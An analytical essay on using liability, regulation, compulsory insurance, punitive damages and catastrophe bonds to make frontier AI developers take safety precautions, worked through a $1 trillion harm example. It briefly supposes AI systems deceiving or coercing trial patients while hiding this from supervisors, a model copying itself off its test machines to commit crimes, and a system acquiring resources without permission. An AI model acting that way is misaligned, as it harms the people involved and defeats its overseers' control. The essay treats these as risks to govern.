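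Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It reduces expected harm by $5 billion, so for society it is well worth the cost. But a firm worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion in the disaster. The precaution reduces the firm's expected loss by only 0.5 per cent of $50 billion, or $0.25 billion, so the firm declines. Only a firm worth at least $200 billion would take the precaution, because 0.5 per cent of $200 billion is $1 billion.

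These figures assume strict liability. A negligence rule would halve the threshold to $100 billion, provided courts would find a firm negligent for omitting the precaution. A firm that took the precaution would owe nothing after a disaster, so it would avoid the whole 1 per cent chance of ruin instead of half of it. A firm worth $150 billion would therefore take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. However, courts may have no settled view of which precautions are necessary for a new technology.

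Shavell also points out that victims cannot claim money a firm has already spent on precautions, which makes care slightly cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt. In this example, the effect lowers the strict-liability threshold only from $200 billion to $199 billion.

Firms that could not pay for the harm they might cause also take on too many dangerous projects. Without the precaution, the $50 billion firm faces an expected loss of $0.5 billion, so a project that would earn it $2 billion looks attractive, even though society's expected loss is $10 billion. With the precaution, the remaining expected loss and the cost of the precaution still total $6 billion, three times what the firm would earn.

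### What present valuations do to the argument

The largest AI developers are now worth much more than $50 billion. In 2025, Trout thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay damages of $20 billion, but that several start-ups probably could not. OpenAI was then worth $300 billion but was losing money, so it might have had to raise the sum from investors, who might have preferred to withdraw. Trout concluded, to his surprise, that inability to pay was not the industry's main distortion.

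That conclusion applies to harms of about $20 billion, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Trout chose the $20 billion figure because it was roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company.

Valuations have risen steeply since he wrote. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, cited a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking funding at that valuation, up from $852 billion in March. At either valuation, OpenAI would have reason to take the $1 billion precaution. The table extends the example to a harm ten times as large and shows the most each firm would pay to cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent under strict liability.

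| Value of the firm | Most it would pay if the harm is $1 trillion | Most it would pay if the harm is $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $852 billion | $4.26 billion | $4.26 billion |
| $1.4 trillion | $5 billion | $7 billion |
| Benefit to society | $5 billion | $50 billion |

For a $1 trillion harm, a valuation of $852 billion removes most of the problem and one of $1.4 trillion removes all of it. The problem returns once the harm exceeds the firm's value, and it is severe at $10 trillion. Even then, a firm worth $852 billion would take the $1 billion precaution, but it would refuse one that cost $10 billion, although society would gain five times that amount. High valuations therefore weaken the argument for regulation when precautions are cheap or the catastrophe is moderate, but barely weaken it for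 expensive precautions against the worst catastrophes.

A valuation also overstates what victims could collect. An AI start-up's valuation mostly reflects hopes of future profit, which a disaster might destroy. Trout observes that much of the company's value is in its algorithms and staff, and staff can leave easily because California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses. Shareholders would still lose their money, which gives them a reason to want care, but little might be left to compensate victims. A rich company might also put its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets.

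Trout's deeper objection is that the model assumes firms care only about the money they have now. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident. This is a guess, but if he is right, it gives little support to relying on lawsuits. People who would not change their behaviour when their company could pay damages are unlikely to respond much to the threat of damages, so a government that wanted more care would have to require it.

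In an existential catastrophe even the richest developer would pay nothing, because nobody would be left to claim damages.

### Harm that victims cannot trace

The third determinant is the chance that a firm escapes being sued. Shavell explains that courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose faulty code brings down a hospital's computers, and three developers' models are equally likely to have written it. Each has a one-in-three chance of being responsible, so none pays. Some courts have instead divided damages according to probability. Under that approach, each developer would pay a third.

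Kolt uses the example of AI coding tools to show how hard it can be to hold an AI developer responsible for harm. When a tool introduces a security flaw, most of the damage falls on people who use the finished software and may never have heard of the tool. They would struggle to show that the tool's developer was at fault, particularly if a programmer should have checked the code. Each person's loss may also be too small to justify a lawsuit, even when the total is enormous. Kolt compares the damage to that from carbon emissions, which harm many people slightly and indirectly.

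This determinant favours regulation more clearly for slow, widespread damage than for a single disaster. Governments would investigate a disaster thoroughly, and the losses would be large enough to be worth suing over. A developer could still dispute its responsibility, for example by arguing that criminals who used its model to make a weapon had caused the harm.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts presume that a developer's breach of certain safety duties had caused the victim's loss. It would also have let them order companies to disclose evidence. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

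### Administrative cost and the overall balance

Liability has an advantage on the fourth determinant because it costs little until somebody suffers harm, whereas a regulator needs staff even in years when nothing goes wrong. Shavell notes that this saving may be large when accidents are unlikely, as catastrophes presumably are.

For frontier AI, the difference in cost between regulation and liability is probably small relative to the stakes. Few companies can build the most capable systems, so a regulator would have few to supervise. If supervision cost $100 million a year for ten years, the total would be $1 billion, a quarter of society's $4 billion net gain from the single precaution in the example. Liability would also become expensive after a catastrophe, when courts might face millions of claims.

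Two determinants therefore favour liability and two favour regulation, but their importance varies by risk. A developer's better knowledge helps only if the developer has a reason to use it. When the possible harm is many times what the developer could pay, the developer may know which precaution would work and still not take it.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that either liability or regulation could be the better system, since regulators lack knowledge and firms may escape paying for harm, but that using both is generally better than using either alone. Regulation can set a minimum that every developer must meet, while liability encourages a firm to go further where it knows of a cheap way to do so. Liability also limits the damage if officials set the minimum too low, whether through ignorance or because the industry has captured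 them.

### Other reasons the market may supply too little safety

Kolt argues that developers spend too little on safety mainly because competition rewards them for releasing capable systems quickly and because most of the cost of a failure falls on others. The strength of the competitive pressure remains an empirical question, but the second reason would apply even to a developer with no rivals.

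Poor information makes both problems worse. If programmers cannot tell whether a coding tool writes secure code, they will not pay extra for a safer one, so developers gain nothing by making their tools safer. Kolt adds that developers may not know how to guarantee safety even for a customer who asks for it. When he wrote, only about 2 per cent of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety. That figure measures researchers' attention to safety, but not how much more safety research would have been worth funding.

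The public-good problem affects some kinds of safety research more than others. Trout distinguishes between improving existing methods and exploring new ones. Developers have put a lot of work into training models on people's ratings of their answers, partly because this improves the product. They have less reason to pay for basic research into how to control an AI system that nobody can trust. Such research is expensive from the start, may fail, and produces results that are easy to copy.

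Trout cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research prioritised more. A larger share wanted it prioritised "much" more when the examples did not include biased decisions by AI, which suggests to him that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. These opinions are modest evidence of a market failure, because they come from people inside the field, some of whom might benefit from the extra funding.

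### Matching the instrument to the failure

The table pairs each failure with the instrument that suits it best.

| Failure | Instrument that fits | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Only developers know about test results and accidents | Duties to publish information and report incidents | Honest reports that outsiders can compare |
| Outsiders cannot tell whether developers' claims are true | Independent audits | Skilled auditors with access to the systems |
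| The developer could not pay for the harm | Safety standards or licences | Officials who know which precautions work |
| Each developer is afraid to spend time on testing alone | Standards that bind all competitors | Coverage of rivals in other countries |
| Harm is too diffuse for victims to sue | Safety standards or a tax on expected harm | An estimate of the total harm |
| Rivals benefit from one firm's safety research | Public grants or joint research | A way to choose promising projects |

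Disclosure is the mildest option. It helps customers more than outsiders, because customers can buy from someone else. But it also helps outsiders indirectly, because governments need the information to write sensible standards.

A safety standard can work where liability fails because the fine for breaking it does not have to be as large as the harm from a disaster. In the example, skipping the precaution saves the $50 billion firm $1 billion but loses it a benefit of $0.25 billion, for a net gain of $0.75 billion. If the firm were sure to be fined, a fine of more than $0.75 billion would change its decision, and it could afford to pay. If inspectors caught only half of all breaches, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion. Officials must also know that the precaution exists and works. Where nobody knows that yet, disclosure and research have to come first.

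A licence lets officials stop an activity before it begins, which matters most when the harm would be irreversible. Kolt describes a 2023 framework by US senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would have required developers of general-purpose AI to get a licence from an independent body with the power to audit them.

The power to withdraw a licence can also strengthen an industry's own safety efforts. According to Trout, the American nuclear industry's safety organisation once leaked damaging information to the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of two senior executives at a company that owned a nuclear plant. The leak would have been far less threatening if the regulator could not have shut plants down.

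Officials could also license only firms rich enough to pay for the harm they might cause. A minimum of $200 billion in assets would ensure that every licensed firm took the precaution in the example. Shavell considers such requirements crude because they exclude people whose activity would do more good than harm. In AI, they would exclude most start-ups and university laboratories, even careful ones, and leave only a few very large companies.

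A tax would charge developers for the risk they create, whether or not an accident happened. Shavell gives the example of pollution with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. A firm with $100,000 could not pay for the accident, but it could pay a tax equal to the expected harm, $10,000. In the AI example, the tax would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it. The $50 billion firm could afford either, and it would spend $1 billion on the precaution to save $5 billion in tax.

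How well the tax works depends on how accurately officials estimate the risk. If they believed that the precaution cut the risk from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, taking it would reduce the firm's tax by only $0.5 billion. The firm would then decline to take it, even with the $0.25 billion benefit to itself. Shavell notes that governments seldom use such taxes compared with liability and regulation. For a disaster with no precedent, calculating the tax would be harder than requiring a precaution that experts agree is worthwhile.

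### What the laws of 2025 and 2026 address

Most of the American and European AI proposals that Kolt surveyed in 2023 concerned immediate harms such as biased decisions. He found gaps in how they dealt with general-purpose systems, criminal misuse and damage to society's institutions. Lawmakers have since passed rules aimed specifically at the most capable models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also send state officials summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The act protects employees who raise concerns, which gives outsiders another source of information.

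SB 53 therefore mainly addresses the problem that only developers have certain information. It does not require a licence or an independent audit, and each developer decides how much risk its plan allows. The state can fine a company that breaks its own published plan, which gives the plan some force but may also encourage developers to promise less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas skipping the precaution in the example was worth $750 million to the firm.

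The act also does little about harm spread across many incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Faulty code that cost ten million people $200 each in separate incidents would do $2 billion of damage without meeting the definition. The act also starts the planning process for a public computing cluster, which could help scientists outside the companies if the state pays for it.

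New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety plans, and it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have set a vague safety standard by prohibiting the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version relies mainly on publication and reporting, so it too improves information without making developers any more able to pay for a disaster.

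Like the other two state laws, Illinois' SB 315 raises the issue of whether anyone outside the company must check its claims. An independent audit would address selective reporting of test results. But unless the auditor could also require changes, the audit would not stop a developer that reported a danger accurately and went ahead because most of the loss would fall on others.

The EU's AI Act goes further than the California and New York laws. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the riskiest models must also test them, protect them against theft, reduce risks to society as a whole and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These rules address developers' private knowledge. They also address part of the co-ordination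 problem, because they bind everyone who sells such models in the EU, and can cover diffuse harm, because they are not limited to single incidents.

The possible fines are also much larger. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum is $900 million. That would outweigh the $750 million saving in the example only if the chance of the Commission detecting the breach and imposing the full fine were greater than five in six. The Commission would also have to show that the law required that particular precaution, which is difficult while the rules leave developers to propose many of their own safety measures. A developer can also comply with all of these duties and still be unable to pay for a catastrophe that happens anyway.

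## The case for liability and compulsory insurance

A government could leave decisions about precautions to developers and still deal with firms too poor to pay for a disaster by making developers liable for the harm they cause and requiring them to insure against it. A developer would then pay for its risk every year through the premium, even if no accident happened. The insurer would have to pay the claims, so it would have a reason to check how careful the developer was.

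The legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes the boldest case for liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that lawsuits should be central to governing AI, while some colleagues see them mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators write proper rules. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law already imposes strict liability for both, and Weil wants the same for AI developers. His essay *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two obstacles in American law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss.

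Strict liability alone has little effect on a firm that could pay for only a fraction of the harm it might cause, so its supporters would also require insurance. Weil's proposal, as described in a Harvard College (2026) talk announcement, combines strict liability with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and with punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

### How an insurer can reduce harm

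Legal scholars call the idea "regulation by insurance". An insurer can influence its customer at every stage of a policy.

Before selling a policy, an insurer examines the applicant and can refuse cover or require precautions. Cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking and data breaches, often require multi-factor authentication, which means users need more than a password to log in. Trout suggests AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read.

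The insurer then sets a premium that reflects the risk. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. A plant owner can therefore recover part of the cost of a precaution through a lower premium, even if no accident ever happens.

Insurers can continue inspections while the policy runs. Some car insurers, for example, offer discounts to drivers who agree to have their driving recorded. Trout cites Jin and Vasserman's finding that drivers who accepted monitoring became 30 per cent safer, although they were already safer than average.

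Most policies also require the customer to pay the first part of each loss, called the deductible. This gives the customer a reason to avoid accidents even when the insurer cannot see how careful the customer is. After an accident, the insurer can refuse to pay a customer who broke the terms of the policy.

Insurers sometimes pay for safety research as well. American car insurers fund an institute that tests how well cars survive crashes, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. An insurer that covers much of the market gets much of the benefit of such research through fewer claims, even if rival carmakers copy the results.

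This effort can be profitable because an insurer that has sold a policy at a fixed price keeps the money it would have paid on any claim it prevents. Lower risks also let it cut premiums and win customers. Large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, cites workers' compensation as a success. In the 1910s, the law made American employers liable for workplace injuries. Insurers then employed inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to insurers, because technology was also improving.

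### What cover would do in the $1 trillion example

In the previous section, a firm worth $50 billion had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion harm. It declined a $1 billion precaution that would have halved that chance, because its own expected loss would have fallen by only $0.25 billion.

If the firm must also carry $150 billion of cover, at a premium equal to the insurer's expected claims, it pays $1.5 billion (1 per cent of $150 billion) without the precaution and $0.75 billion with it. The precaution therefore saves the firm $0.75 billion on the premium and $0.25 billion on its own expected loss, which together equal the precaution's $1 billion cost. If the firm had to carry more than $150 billion of cover, it would take the precaution.

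| Cover | Premium without the precaution | Premium with the precaution | Firm's total gain from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | $0.25 billion |
| $2 billion | $0.02 billion | $0.01 billion | $0.26 billion |
| $20 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.35 billion |
| $150 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion | $1 billion |
| $950 billion | $9.5 billion | $4.75 billion | $5 billion |

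The firm's gain matches the benefit to society only in the last row. No developer could buy that much cover. According to Trout, all American property and liability insurers together have only about $1.1 trillion of spare capital. With $20 billion of cover, roughly the limit for a single company, the firm would still not take the precaution.

In practice, premiums exceed expected claims, which strengthens the incentive. If the insurer charged four times its expected claims, $37.5 billion of cover would be enough, because halving the premium would again save the firm $0.75 billion. That much cover is still nearly twice what the market offers.

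The calculation also depends on the insurer noticing the precaution and believing it works. If the insurer charged the same premium either way, the firm would gain only the original $0.25 billion.

### When insurance makes firms less careful

Moral hazard could cancel these gains. Suppose the same firm could cause a smaller accident costing $40 billion, and a $0.1 billion precaution would cut its probability from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Without insurance, the firm would take the precaution, because it would bear the whole loss and the precaution would reduce its expected loss by $0.2 billion. If an insurer covered the whole loss for a fixed premium, the precaution would save the firm nothing, so the firm would not take it.

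The $1 trillion accident, by contrast, would exhaust both the cover and the firm's assets. The firm would still lose everything it owned, so insurance at a fixed premium would leave it no less careful than before. Moral hazard is therefore mainly a problem for accidents the firm could have paid for. Weil's remedy is for the insurance to pay only after the developer has used up its own assets. In the example, the firm would then bear the whole cost of the $40 billion accident itself and would take the precaution again.

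Studies of other industries have found that insurance can either increase or reduce risk. Trout cites Cohen and Dehejia, who found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. He also reports that insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to increase the harm, while insurance against rare, serious pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to reduce it. The pollution findings support insuring the largest risks, but they may not apply to AI, because engineers understand leaking tanks far better than anyone understands AI disasters.

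### Trout's two questions

Trout's 2025 paper proposes a way to predict whether insurance will reduce harm in a given industry. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in the answer. He says he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

Trout first asks whether something already distorts firms' decisions about safety in a way that insurance could correct. If firms already took the right amount of care, insurance could not improve on that and might make them careless. He doubts that inability to pay is the main distortion among AI developers, so he looks for others.

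Trout expects insurance to help little with accidents that harm a developer's own customers, because the developer already wants to keep those customers. He expects it to help more with rare accidents that harm outsiders, such as a model copying itself to other computers during testing and committing serious crimes before anyone can shut it down. No customer would have used the model yet, so the developer would have no complaints or lost sales to learn from.

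People also often treat a very small probability of disaster as zero, and founders of start-ups tend to be overconfident. The developer most willing to race ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Managers who expect to leave within a few years have little reason to spend money on preventing an accident that might happen in twenty years.

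Developers also share a reputation. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 hurt the whole American nuclear industry, and an AI accident could do the same to every AI developer. Each developer would like the others to pay for preventing one. Even a well-intentioned developer could release a dangerous system that it wrongly believed was safe, and the more developers there are, the more likely one of them is to make that mistake.

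Trout argues that insurers are better placed to deal with these problems. An insurer that covers several developers does not care which of them wins the race, and insurance regulators require it to prepare for rare losses. There have been no AI disasters, so the insurer has no more data on them than the developers do, but it has the advantage of a financial reason to think about them.

Trout's second question is whether insurers will make the effort to prevent losses. Insurance staff told him that policies above about $100 million get much more attention than smaller ones. Specialist insurers tend to prevent more losses than general ones, and mutuals, which their policyholders own, have the best record. Competition can discourage prevention, because after one insurer spends money making a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium.

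The liability rule can also affect an insurer's incentive to prevent accidents. An insurer can reduce claims by preventing accidents or by hiring lawyers to fight lawsuits. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a firm's care by the standards of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry might prefer those standards to stay low. Strict liability removes that motive, because a firm has to pay for the harm it causes even if it met the standards.

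Some risks are hard for insurers to reduce under any rule. Many people who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued only decades later, when it was too late for higher premiums to change how firms behaved. The risk of deliberate attacks is also hard to reduce, because attackers change their methods.

Trout does not estimate the size of any of these effects. His framework helps identify industries where insurance might work, but it cannot show that the gains for frontier AI would exceed the costs.

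### A narrow, deep mandate

Trout doubts that developers will buy enough insurance voluntarily, so he wants the government to require it. He warns against requiring many companies to carry policies of about $100 million for everyday harms. Insurers would compete for that business, do little to study the risks in advance, and exclude catastrophes if the law let them.

His preferred mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and cover only specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover. Insurers could not exclude threats they usually refuse to cover, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or a biological weapons attack.

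The developer could not buy the cover from an insurer it owned. Many large companies have such a subsidiary, known as a pure captive, and Trout expects Google and Microsoft would otherwise use theirs. A captive is unlikely to challenge its parent's plans, and it can do nothing about problems the industry shares. The insurer would also need a rating of A or better from AM Best, an agency that judges whether insurers can pay their claims.

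The main difficulty is finding insurers willing to sell the policies. Trout's contacts thought that a few insurers might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured. He expects that nobody would offer more than $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly, at a higher price, if the developers did not. Either way, a single specialist insurer would probably cover the whole industry.

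With $2 billion of cover, the price of insurance would have little effect on safety. In the $1 trillion example, the precaution would cut a premium equal to expected claims by only $10 million. If the insurer instead charged 10 per cent of the sum insured, the premium would be $200 million. Even if the precaution halved that premium, it would save $100 million, still far less than it costs.

The mandate would therefore have to work mainly through conditions and inspections. A developer that could not operate without cover would have to do what the insurer asked, so the insurer would have much the same power as a licensing authority. But an insurer that could lose no more than $2 billion would have little reason to demand a $1 billion precaution that reduced its expected claims by $10 million. That limit is far too low if Trout is wrong to think that, beyond some level, greater liability would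 hardly change how much anyone spent on safety.

A mutual might demand more, because its members would also want to protect the industry's reputation, which is worth far more than $2 billion to them. But the developers would elect its board. Trout argues that no single member could control the mutual, but that would not help if all the members wanted weak rules. American nuclear operators set up their own mutual and safety organisation only after Three Mile Island, although many had carried liability insurance for years.

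### Punitive damages for harm that nobody could pay for

Compulsory insurance cannot make an insurer pay for human extinction. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them.

Weil imagines an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. Too few people volunteer, so the system deceives or coerces some of them instead of telling its supervisors, and several suffer serious side effects. The patients can sue for their injuries. The case also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people, which in other circumstances might have caused a catastrophe. He would make the developer pay for that risk as well.

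*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, which Weil also wrote, gives a formula for the punitive damages S that each victim would receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. If the system created a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, N would be a millionth of the value of everything extinction would destroy. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total loss the developer could be expected to cause and compensate.

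The last two terms measure how closely the victim's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. EP is the elasticity of that risk with respect to the injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by 10 per cent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all harms the developer could compensate.

In the $1 trillion example, $950 billion of the harm would go unpaid, so a 1 per cent chance of disaster makes N equal to $9.5 billion. Suppose the system causes $100 million of smaller injuries, including a $2 million loss to one victim whose injury has twice the average elasticity. She would receive $380 million in punitive damages ($9.5 billion × 0.02 × 2), in addition to compensation for her $2 million loss. A victim whose injury was unrelated to the catastrophic risk would receive no punitive damages.

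The elasticity terms are meant to stop developers from evading the rule. Weil accepts that liability might encourage developers to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much about the catastrophic risk. Under his formula, a developer that prevented some of the small injuries but left N unchanged would owe the same punitive damages, unless it prevented every injury that could lead to a lawsuit.

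That exception matters because many dangerous systems might never cause a smaller accident. If the chance of a warning accident were 1 in 10, a developer that owed $9.5 billion after one would expect to pay only $0.95 billion. The precaution would halve that, saving $0.475 billion, and would reduce the expected loss of the firm's own assets by $0.25 billion. These savings total $0.725 billion, less than the precaution's $1 billion cost, so the firm would not take it. A court could correct for this by charging ten times as much, but then the firm would owe $95 billion, nearly twice what it is worth.

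Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections to punitive damages for harm that has not happened. They would be new in American law and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small accidents closely related to the catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Courts' estimates of how closely an accident is related to that risk would vary widely and leave out much of what experts know. Developers would then get such a vague signal about which risks to reduce that they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers.

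Weil agrees that N and the elasticities are hard to estimate. He suggests that specialists test whether a system could cause each type of catastrophe and, if it could, how likely it would be to do so. Adding up the expected harm would give only a lower limit for N, because nobody can list every way things could go wrong. Juries would then have more than a guess, but two honest experts' estimates could still differ by a factor of a hundred, and the damages would differ by as much.

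### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Investors could provide some of the money that insurers will not, as they already do for hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version of these bonds for AI.

A developer would set up a separate legal entity to issue the bond and hold the investors' money in safe assets. Every year the developer would pay the investors interest, which works like an insurance premium. If no catastrophe happened before the bond matured, the investors would get their money back. If one did, some or all of the money would go towards compensation.

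The contract has to define the event that triggers a payout. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources without permission, would release the money quickly, but it is hard to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. Paying when the whole industry's losses from AI pass a threshold would avoid arguments over which developer was responsible, but it would also weaken each developer's reason to be careful. The proposal suggests combining the first two triggers, so that a measurable event would move the money into a holding account until a court confirmed liability.

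The proposed price rests on the assumption that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would want an extra return of four to six times that. The developer would pay the sum of the two, which is 10 to 14 per cent of the cover a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Under the proposal, cover is expected to grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

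Independent assessors would rate each developer's safety, and developers with poor ratings would pay more. The reward for safety would initially be small, since a developer that halved its $10 million payment would save $5 million a year.

The price might be more useful as information. Investors would lose money if they underestimated the danger, and they could study the developers' test results and audits before buying. A sudden rise in the price of one developer's bonds would suggest that investors had become worried about that developer. AI Frontiers argues that failing to sell the bonds at a plausible price would also be informative, because the risk might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed.

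It would be hard to work out a probability from the price. An interest rate of 12 per cent could mean an expected loss of 2 per cent plus an extra return of 10 per cent, or an expected loss of 4 per cent plus an extra return of 8 per cent. Investors would also want a higher return because an AI disaster would probably hit technology shares at the same time. Some might stay away because they did not trust the trigger. The price would contain almost no information about the risk of extinction, since repayment would not matter to investors who expected to be dead. Differences in price between developers' bonds are likely to be more informative than the price of any single bond.

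### The record of cyber insurance

*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), by Abraham and Schwarcz, is the best-known critique of regulation by insurance. According to Trout, it argues that insurers often fail to control moral hazard or to cooperate, and that they underprice risks to win business. Some encourage customers to comply only superficially or to hide information that could be used in court. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can be effective, which is one reason Trout wants a specialist insurer for AI.

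Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) apply the criticism to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, using cyber insurance as their evidence. Cyber insurance is a good comparison because it also covers a technology that changes quickly and that customers understand better than insurers do. According to Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers struggled to tell how risky an individual company was. The insurers set premiums largely by company size and industry, so a company that improved its security might save little.

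Their most damaging finding is that, after an attack, insurers sometimes supply lawyers who stop outside investigators from telling the company what they found, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. The company is then less likely to lose in court but more likely to suffer the same attack again. An AI insurer might do the same after a near miss, when developers would benefit most from learning what went wrong.

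Trout replies that even crude premiums discourage risky activity. Suppose an insurer charged the $50 billion firm 1 per cent for $150 billion of cover, whether or not it took the precaution. The firm would still decline the precaution, but it would reconsider the project in the previous section, which would earn it $2 billion while creating an expected loss to society of $10 billion. The $1.5 billion premium and the $0.5 billion expected loss of the firm's own assets would use up the project's earnings. The premium discourages the project only if the cover is large. With $2 billion of cover, the premium would be $20 million and the firm would go ahead.

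He also argues that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and broadly agree on which security measures to require. AI insurers could test models directly by trying to make them misbehave, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant. Such tests would help most with faults that insurers know to look for.

Cyber insurance has been profitable too. In 2017, American cyber insurers paid out about 32 per cent of their premiums in claims, despite two large international attacks. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout blames on the pandemic. These figures show that insurers can avoid ruin, partly because they exclude or limit cover for catastrophes, but they don't show that insurance made companies safer. Nuclear insurance provides better evidence that insurers can judge a rare danger. In the 1970s,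 nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years.

Trout proposes two legal changes to stop insurers from hiding evidence. Victims would not have to prove negligence, so a report that revealed it would do less damage in court, and a duty to report incidents would make them harder to conceal. Developers could still dispute whether their system caused the harm, so they would still have some use for lawyers. The government would also have to write and enforce disclosure rules, so insurance would depend on some of the regulation that its supporters hope to reduce.

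Some critics worry that private regulation would give governments less reason to build their own expertise. Trout takes this seriously, but notes that insurers sometimes develop safety standards that governments later adopt. He also thinks private regulation tends to work better when firms fear that the government will step in if it fails, and that threat is credible only if the government has officials who can recognise the failure.

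## The case for the state as insurer of last resort

Compulsory insurance would leave most of a very large loss uncovered. In the $1 trillion example, insurers might pay $20 billion and the developer might pay $50 billion from its own assets, leaving victims about $930 billion short. They would ask the government for the rest.

Trout argues that no government can credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help. Supporters of a public backstop (a government promise to pay losses above what private insurance covers) conclude from this that taxpayers already insure the largest risks without collecting a premium. They want the government to make the promise openly, settle beforehand who pays what, and ask for a fee or safety measures in return.

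The harm from the unwritten promise depends on whom the government would rescue. If it compensated victims but let the developer go bankrupt, the developer would still lose everything it owned and would have as much reason to be careful as before. If it rescued the developer too, shareholders would keep the profits from risky projects and escape part of the losses. Trout and colleagues report that the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the American stock market's returns since ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and a government might hesitate to let such important companies fail.

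### What a state can do that an insurer cannot

The best-known account of this role is the historian David Moss's *When All Else Fails* (2004), which describes American government as a manager of risk that first protected businesses, through limited liability and bankruptcy law, then workers, and later citizens in general. A state can make everyone join an insurance scheme, so low-risk people cannot leave. It can also tax and borrow, so people believe its promises to pay. Limited liability complicates the case for a backstop, because it is one reason firms can cause more harm than they have to pay for.

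A national government can charge less than a private insurer to cover a catastrophe because it can borrow after the loss. In the town where either all 10,000 houses burn or none does, a private insurer had to keep $2 billion available at all times, so it charged $20,000 a house. A government could charge the expected loss, $2,000 a house, and borrow the $2 billion if the fire came. Repaying that sum over 30 years at 4 per cent interest would cost about $116 million a year.

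In *A proposal for a US federal property reinsurer*, Collier, Keys and Mulder (2026) apply this argument to natural disasters. Their "US Re" would cover home insurers and reinsurers against extremely severe events. Claims Journal (2026) quotes them arguing that a federal reinsurer could manage such risks at a lower and steadier cost than private reinsurers. They want US Re to charge for the risk it takes, limit itself to correcting market failures and keep its promises credible.

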